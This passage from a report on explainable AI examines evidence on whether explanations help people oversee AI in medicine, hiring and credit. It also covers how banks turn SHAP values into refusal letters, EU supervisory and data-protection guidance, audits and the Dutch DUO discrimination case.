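*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was in 73% of cases, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. With these proportions, explanations would raise average accuracy as long as they lowered accuracy by less than 17 points when the AI was wrong (0.73 × 6.3 / 0.27).

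A provider could therefore truthfully advertise that doctors are more accurate with its explanations, even though they catch fewer of the system's errors. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can oversee the system should ask how accurate they are in only the cases where the system is wrong.

### What seems to decide the result

#### Knowledge to check the explanation against

Explanations seem to help most when people can compare them with what they see or know for themselves. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments, one in manufacturing and one in medicine, comparing people who got only an AI's predictions with people who also got heat maps. In the first, workers at an electronics factory assessed products for defects 9,600 times in total, and the heat maps improved their performance. A worker can look at a highlighted spot on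 a circuit board and decide whether there is a defect.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit from explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason. A specialist can look at the photograph to check a claim that a mole has an irregular border.

Expertise in the subject isn't always enough to oversee a system. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see the X-rays too, but they also had to recognise that a highlighted bone showed a fault in the model.

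A loan officer has even less to check a score against, because nothing in an application file shows whether the applicant will repay. An attribution can show the officer that a short credit history lowered the score, but not whether this applicant is an exception. The EDPS notes that people who review credit scores or job performance evaluations often lack a natural baseline for judging the system's output. It considers interpretable models, such as decision trees, better suited to these cases. Many Annex III uses are of this kind, so the good results from the factory may not carry over to them.

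#### Time

The evidence on time is less direct, because these experiments didn't compare hurried overseers with unhurried ones. But checking an explanation takes time, and employers often buy AI systems to save it. A recruiter who has to process 200 CVs in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If she spends two of them reading the CV, she has 24 seconds left to read the explanation, compare it with the CV and decide whether to disagree.

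A better explanation does little to help people oversee a system if they aren't allowed to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that excessive workloads, poor training and unclear rules made this difficult, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited it.

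#### Form

Research on how simple explanations should be looks contradictory. In the antidepressant experiment, easily understood explanations were associated with worse choices when the advice was wrong. But the EDPS also cites a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias and that people value them most when the task is difficult and the explanation is simple.

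The two findings may be compatible if "simple" means something different in each. "Low score because of lack of experience" is easy to read, but the recruiter has to go through the whole CV to check it. "No forklift licence found", with the qualifications section highlighted, is just as short, and she can check it in seconds. Adding detail doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Knowing (Not) to Know* lists earlier studies in which explanations overloaded people with information or led them to look for confirmation of what they already believed.

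Another option is to show people evidence about the case instead of an explanation of the model. *Show me the evidence* describes methods that make people weigh the evidence for themselves. An employer could also have the recruiter record her own view of the applicant before she sees the score. The EDPS says some radiologists work this way, and that it can reduce automation bias. It takes longer, however, so lack of time is again a problem.

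### When overseers know about the bias

People may recognise a bad reason without acting on it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 people do timed arithmetic and decide how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two of these people as a potential employee or borrower. They earned more if the people they chose had performed well. One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" model that used neither.

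Both models used LIME to grade every characteristic of an applicant. The generic model might show two plus signs for "male" and two minus signs for "female". The researchers also explicitly told the second group that relying on this system could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the generic model's bias was disclosed very clearly. The group with the generic model favoured men, whereas the group without AI had favoured women.

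Participants didn't follow the advice blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But a slight influence on each choice was enough to reverse the direction of discrimination across the group.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because everyone who got AI advice also saw the grades. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they represented their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A retailer could give its recruiters that guidance without any explanation method.

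*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that explanations can prompt people to intervene. Participants played lenders who used an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI if the explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers, even though its recommendation would have earned the most profit.

However, when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance was weaker when the explanations were presented as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. This looks like wilful ignorance, since people who don't know that a profitable recommendation is discriminatory can follow it with a clear conscience. A bank that rewards loan officers for repayments should therefore expect some of them not to view an explanation if they have to click a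 button to see it.

### What the Data Protection Supervisor advises

In late 2025 the EDPS published two documents that are hard to reconcile. In its November guidance on AI risks, written for EU institutions, the EDPS (2025) calls interpretability and explainability a "sine qua non" and says explainability is needed, among other things, so that people can readily identify a model's errors and biases. The guidance suggests considering LIME or SHAP. One of its examples is a heat map that helps radiologists understand why a model diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray. In a similar situation, Jabbour and colleagues found no significant protection against biased advice.

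Two months earlier, the paper on human oversight had listed "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among common but flawed assumptions. It argued that explanation tools mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal when a system faces a case it can't handle, and that a coherent explanation could even make a biased model look legitimate. Yet it also says that a system's decisions should be explainable, and recommends SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals for models too complex to interpret.

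The documents conflict less when institutions that use explanations are considered separately from individual officials who do. An institution testing a system before buying it can follow up a suspicious attribution with further tests, as developers do with saliency maps, but an official judging a single case usually can't. The November guidance is mostly about institutions, but it is just as optimistic in its example of a radiologist, who judges single cases.

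In May 2026 the EDPS followed up with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. The checklist includes plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision, and confidence scores for the system's outputs. Most of its other points do not concern explanations. They include limits on workload, regular tests of how staff decide without the system, records of every override, and planted errors to keep staff attentive.

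None of these documents binds a private bank, but a bank could plant errors to test whether its explanations work. It could give half its loan officers explanations with the scores and the other half only the scores, plant the same errors for both groups, and count how many each group catches. The test should also include correct scores with wrong explanations, because either can be wrong without the other. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) considered both kinds of error when it compared written and visual explanations in clinical decision support.

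### Whether affected persons can use an explanation

A refused applicant has to check only one decision, and she knows things about it that the loan officer doesn't. If the bank's letter says that past arrears lowered her score, and she has never missed a payment, she can send her bank statements. She is the person best able to check the explanation for mistakes in her data, but she is much less able to notice a fault in the model, such as a penalty for short credit histories that is too harsh on recent immigrants.

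Attribution scores can mislead even a careful reader. The applicant in the loan formula was 50 points short, and under one baseline her missing direct debit had a Shapley value of −30. She would naturally conclude that setting one up wouldn't have been enough. A counterfactual would show her that it would have been.

Counterfactual explanations have some experimental support. The review of medical imaging describes a study that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of explanation for a model's output. Those who saw counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another attribution method. The study is one of only eight, or 15.7% of those covered, that the review rates as having a low risk of bias.

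But these participants were not disputing a decision about themselves. Someone who has just been denied a loan or lost a job may read an explanation more carefully, or more suspiciously, than a volunteer. The EDPS says an explanation should enable the person to understand, review and challenge the decision, so she also has to find the weak point in the decision and know what evidence would refute it.

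The results for lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues suggest a risk with well-written refusal letters. If fluent text from a language model makes people trust a wrong diagnosis, it might also persuade an applicant that a wrong refusal was right, so that she doesn't contest it. Her satisfaction with the letter would not be evidence that it had helped her. A bank could learn more by giving volunteers a fictional applicant's records and a refusal letter that falsely cites a missed payment, then counting how many notice the error.

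## How companies use these methods to justify decisions

Lenders that use SHAP rarely show the values to refused applicants. They usually turn them into a few standard reasons, send those to the applicant and keep the rest for their auditors and supervisors. Someone at the lender makes a choice at every stage, and some information is lost.

### From a score to a letter

Suppose a bank's credit model has several hundred decision trees and 40 inputs. The bank requires a score of at least 510 for a loan, and an applicant scores 470. The software compares her with recently approved customers, who score 580 on average, and divides the 110-point gap among the inputs. The bank has assigned each input to a category, and each category has a standard reason for refusal.

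| Input | SHAP value | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | −34 | Payment history |
| Share of card limit in use | −22 | Borrowing |
| Loan applications in the past six months | −20 | Borrowing |
| Accounts opened in the past year | −18 | Borrowing |
| Income | −16 | Income and employment |
| Years at current address | −14 | Length of history |
| Age of oldest account | −12 | Length of history |
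| Years with current employer | +12 | Income and employment |
| 32 other inputs together | +14 | Various |

Leaving aside the 32 small inputs, borrowing lowered her score by 60 points, payment history by 34 and length of credit history by 26. Income and employment together lowered it by only 4, because her steady job offset most of the effect of her low income. The bank sends her the top three reasons: "The main reasons were your existing borrowing, your payment history and the length of your credit history."

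The bank can trace each of these reasons to the model's output, but the letter still misleads her. Late payments were the most influential single input, and borrowing comes first only because the bank put three inputs into that category. Her income lowered her score by 16 points, but she won't find that out, so she can't object if the bank recorded it wrongly. "Length of your credit history" also conceals that the bank counted how long she has lived at her address. If she immigrated recently, she may want to dispute that input most.

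The bank also can't tell from the SHAP values whether she would have gained the missing 40 points by borrowing less. It would have to rerun the model to find out.

| Step | What the bank chooses | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The pass mark | How often scores near 470 are wrong |
| SHAP values | The comparison group and the way of filling in missing inputs | Joint effects, which SHAP splits among the inputs |
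| Categories | Which inputs belong together | Effects that cancel out, such as income |
| Letter | How many reasons to give, and in what words | The size of each effect, and inputs such as the address |
| File for the supervisor | What to store | This applicant, if the file covers only the model's average behaviour |

An examiner can reproduce every step only if the bank has stored the model version, the applicant's data, the comparison group, all 40 SHAP values, the list of categories and the letter. A bank employee would need the same records to answer an applicant who asks for an explanation under the consumer credit rules. Banks often prepare charts for management showing which inputs matter most on average, but these would not help the examiner or the employee.

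### How common the methods are

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for bank supervision, asked the industry about explanation methods in a consultation on capital models. Banks with a supervisor's permission can use their own models, called internal ratings-based (IRB) models, to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and, from that, how much capital to hold.

The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) reports that Shapley values are the most common tool for explaining machine learning, at 40%, followed by better reporting and documentation (28%), graphical tools (20%) and sensitivity analysis (8%). The EBA describes the 40% as a share of respondents, but there were only 14, and 40% of 14 is 5.6. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 25 (10, 7, 5 and 2), so they are probably shares of the total number of times respondents mentioned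 a tool.

The consultation began in November 2021, and eight of the 14 replies came from associations, so the figures are old and rough. They also don't show how many lenders use SHAP when writing to customers. According to the EBA, banks that use machine learning in credit use it mainly to decide whether to lend, and much less to calculate capital requirements.

According to FBF's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, members of this French banking federation did not use sophisticated machine learning in their capital models because they found it hard to interpret and implement, and doubted that regulators would accept it. Another *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* describes several banks that were developing such models, or had nearly finished them, and were waiting to see whether they could submit them. A third *Response to discussion on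 machine learning for IRB models* mentions that an approved system for rating companies already had a machine learning component.

Bank executives seem more willing to accept opaque models than one would expect from the rules. In a mid-2026 survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. Only 18% reported fully operational governance processes for their AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software, sponsored the survey. Executives who would consider less transparent AI have also not committed to using it.

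### What bank supervisors accept

The EBA deliberately avoids listing acceptable models or explanation methods. It recommends that a bank using machine learning for capital:

- measure how each input affects the output when the others stay the same, and how much weight each has overall
- check that each relationship makes economic sense
- summarise the main inputs and relationships in a document that everyone who works with the model can understand
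- avoid complexity that does not significantly improve predictions.

The EBA sets no figure for "significantly", so a bank can't know in advance whether a two-percentage-point gain in accuracy would justify using a model with several hundred trees.

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The ECB (2025) uses "machine learning" to mean complex models with many parameters that are hard to explain, and expressly excludes logistic regression. All else being equal, a bank that uses machine learning should expect closer validation and more reporting to management. The ECB generally treats a switch from a traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, which needs its approval.

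The ECB kept these expectations when it updated the guide in June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026). Banks must adapt explanations to different recipients. They must also assess their explanation tools at least once a year and document the limitations of any tool that is itself a model. A bank that uses SHAP therefore has to examine the tool much as it examines the credit model.

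These supervisors want to know whether the bank understands its model well enough to hold the right amount of capital. A bank could satisfy them by explaining the model's general behaviour very well and still send every refused applicant a letter that explains the refusal poorly. Some of the requirements help applicants indirectly. The EBA expects a credit model's parameters to stay stable and updates to be rare, so advice such as "reduce your card balance" should remain valid for longer. It also recommends that staff who override a rating consider only what the model has not sufficiently taken into account, which should stop a loan officer from counting the same late payment twice.

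#### Where banks keep simpler models

Most banks still calculate capital with some form of regression. The EBA found that banks using machine learning mostly use it to rank borrowers by risk. They use it less to turn the ranks into default rates, because the rates must reflect long-run averages and newer data sources often don't go back far enough.

Banks also use machine learning to help develop and assess simple models. They use it to identify inputs to include, or build a complex "challenger" model to measure how much accuracy they lose by using the simple one. A list of candidate inputs, unlike a letter to a customer, can be somewhat wrong without harming anyone, because the bank tests the resulting model.

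In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), researchers trained a complex model on LendingClub loans, used SHAP to pick the ten most useful inputs, and then trained interpretable models on those ten alone. The results were comparable to those of the complex model with 88.5% fewer inputs, which implies that there were originally 87. One of the interpretable models was an explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up a separate curve for each input. A lender can read each input's contribution from its curve, so it no longer needs SHAP to explain a refusal. However, the study used only one dataset of American loans, and other portfolios may lose more accuracy.

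A bank's lending model can't differ too much from the model it uses to calculate capital requirements, because ratings from the capital model must play an essential role in approving credit. The EBA notes that one could read this as requiring a single rating per borrower. In 2023 it argued that the AI Act should cover only models used to grant loans, but it expected the Act to affect capital models too because of this link. A bank that keeps using a regression for capital also has a reason to keep its lending model simple.

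### An attempt to score the methods

A company that has to choose an explanation method may want a ranking, like the one Sovrano and colleagues published for the AI Act in April 2026. They started from 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 methods, and kept those that appeared in at least ten of the surveys. They then gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 on seven properties:

- naming only inputs that influenced the output
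- omitting none that did
- covering the model's full reasoning
- stability
- resistance to manipulation
- brevity
- level of detail.

The researchers changed every mark that ChatGPT had drafted for them, though its drafts may still have influenced the final marks.

A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, optional ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The researchers excluded methods of the wrong kind, such as those that explain only single decisions where the law requires documentation of the whole model. They divided the remaining methods' marks by 5, averaged them within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and then averaged the three group scores.

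For Article 86, SHAP scored 5 on both faithfulness measures, 4 on both robustness measures, and 3 on brevity. Divided by 5, the group averages are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives an overall score of 0.80.

| Provision of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
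| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules for single decisions, RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build rules, and partial dependence plots (PDPs) show each input's average effect as a curve.

SHAP's lead depends on its two marks of 5 for faithfulness, which the researchers gave for exact Shapley values. They acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful, but Marques-Silva and Huang showed that even exact values can give weight to an input that made no difference to the person's result. If both marks fell to 3, SHAP's score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors. SHAP also got only 3 for completeness, or how fully it covers the model's reasoning, but this doesn't affect its Article 86 score because the researchers listed completeness as not required.

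The researchers tested their ranking by changing the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order of the methods stayed the same. They did not vary the marks, which are more doubtful than the weights. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, also scores 0.67 for Article 86 under the same formula, so the order below first place means little.

Averaging causes a more serious problem because it lets a false explanation make up for its falsity by being brief, which a court would not allow. If a bank told everyone their income was too low, the explanation would be short, perfectly stable and hard to manipulate, so this method would get top marks for everything except faithfulness. Even with the lowest faithfulness score, 0.2, it would score (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.73 for Article 86 and come second.

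Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores don't prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the ten methods. The scores also apply to methods in general, whereas a court would examine the explanation that one person received. The bank's letter could fail because of its categories even if every SHAP value behind it were exact. If a loan officer refused the applicant for reasons of his own, none of the ten methods could recover them.

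### What auditors can check

Internal auditors check a company's controls on behalf of its management. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues describe what these auditors can do with explanation methods. They work for Protiviti, a consultancy that advises companies on such audits. They think auditors can check whether the company has documented its decision logic, whether staff understand the explanations, and whether reviewers have the authority and tools to overrule the system. Logs of decisions, overrides and model updates provide evidence that the controls worked over time. If a system has no explanation function, auditors can add one to test it, though they may need outside experts because programming is not their core skill.

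Damen and colleagues acknowledge that explanation methods can disagree and that developers can use them to hide bias. Above all, they warn that these methods don't guarantee that decisions are "legitimate, reliable, or unbiased". They rate SHAP low for clarity, which suggests that auditors should look at what the customer received as well as the SHAP chart.

The right to complain to an authority under Article 85 of the AI Act does not imply that every AI system needs to be explainable. Article 85 lets people report a suspected breach of the Act but contains no duty to explain, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 is limited to certain high-risk systems.

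In the example of the refused applicant, an auditor could take 50 refusals from the bank's file, rerun the model, recompute the SHAP values and check that each letter lists the right categories. That would catch software errors and invented reasons. But if the bank's categories conceal the address in every letter, all 50 would still pass, because the auditor would only have checked that the bank followed its own procedure.

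### A simple risk profile in the Netherlands

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help select students for checks on whether they did. The profile had three inputs, and students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger, or lived close to their parents. Inspectors could then visit the selected students' addresses.

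After journalists reported in 2023 that students with a migration background seemed to be accused far more often than others, DUO correctly replied that the profile did not use origin. Anyone could have explained a student's score completely without SHAP, for example by saying "You are 19, attend a vocational college and live two kilometres from your parents."

An outside Dutch organisation, Algorithm Audit, then examined the profile, using figures from the national statistics office because DUO doesn't record students' origin. It found that students with a non-European migration background were in the high-risk groups more often than other students, partly because more of them attended vocational colleges and lived near their parents. The minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory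 and unlawful, and the government announced it would repay about 61 million euros to more than 10,000 students.

The discrimination became visible only when researchers combined the profile with data about the people it selected. Publishing the three inputs might have led a reader to suspect the link with origin, but it would not have shown how large the effect was. DUO also lacked good evidence that the inputs were necessary. Past successes are weak evidence for such a profile, because an agency that checks mostly vocational students will find most violations among them.

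### What would justify using arrears

"Arrears lowered your score" can be a faithful explanation even if the bank should not have used the arrears. To justify the decision, the bank needs evidence that using them was lawful, accurate and fair.

The bank first has to show that it was allowed to hold and use the record. In December 2023, for example, the CJEU ruled that credit agencies may not keep data about a person's discharge from insolvency for longer than the public register does. An attribution would accurately show the effect of such data but not that they were out of date. The bank would need to document each record's source, when it must be deleted and the legal basis for using it. For consumer loans, the new directive also forbids lenders from using health or social network data to assess creditworthiness.

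Both the applicant's record and the model need to be accurate. Account statements can show whether the applicant paid late. To show that late payments predict default, the bank can compare otherwise similar borrowers on loans made after it built the model. If 9% of those with a late payment defaulted, against 4% of the others, a late payment helps predict default. If the figures for recent immigrants were 5% and 4%, the same penalty would be too harsh on them. The bank also sees repayments only from people it accepted, so its evidence is weakest for applicants like the one it refused. Some lenders therefore approve a small random sample of applicants who score below the pass mark.

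A convincing explanation can accompany a poor prediction. Damen and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and used LIME to explain why it classified one loan as bad. The main reasons were a low checking account balance and the applicant's young age. By their figures, 38 of the 59 loans that the model classified as bad (64%) were actually good. Their table's rows and columns may be swapped, because only 30% of loans in the full dataset are bad. In that case, the share would be 14 of 35 (40%). Either way, a lender using this model would refuse many applicants who would have repaid, and could still give each of them plausible reasons.

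Fairness is harder to establish, and the EBA's position on it is debatable. In 2023 it argued that a well-functioning and well-governed model that distinguishes between people by credit risk would not in itself violate fundamental rights, because distinguishing by risk is its purpose. This shows that the bank has a legitimate aim, but not that each input is necessary for that aim, and a finding of indirect discrimination usually depends on necessity. The EBA partly recognises this, since it expects banks to find out why a non-financial input predicts default and suggests checking whether a financial one would work just as well.

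In 2018 a Finnish tribunal rejected a purely statistical defence by the credit company Svea Ekonomi. The company had refused a man credit for an online purchase of building materials after scoring him on his gender, first language, age and place of residence, without looking at his own income or payment record. The tribunal found that the company had discriminated against him, and the evidence was a counterfactual explanation that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

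To test whether it needs the address in the refused applicant's score, the bank could retrain its model without addresses and compare the results. If accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.9% while the approval rate for recent immigrants rose from 48% to 55%, the bank would struggle to defend the address as necessary. If accuracy fell by three percentage points and the approval rate hardly changed, its case would be much stronger.

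An applicant can't run this comparison, and the letter she receives won't contain it. But if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, the burden of proof shifts to the bank, as it does to employers. The bank will then need these figures to show that it didn't discriminate.
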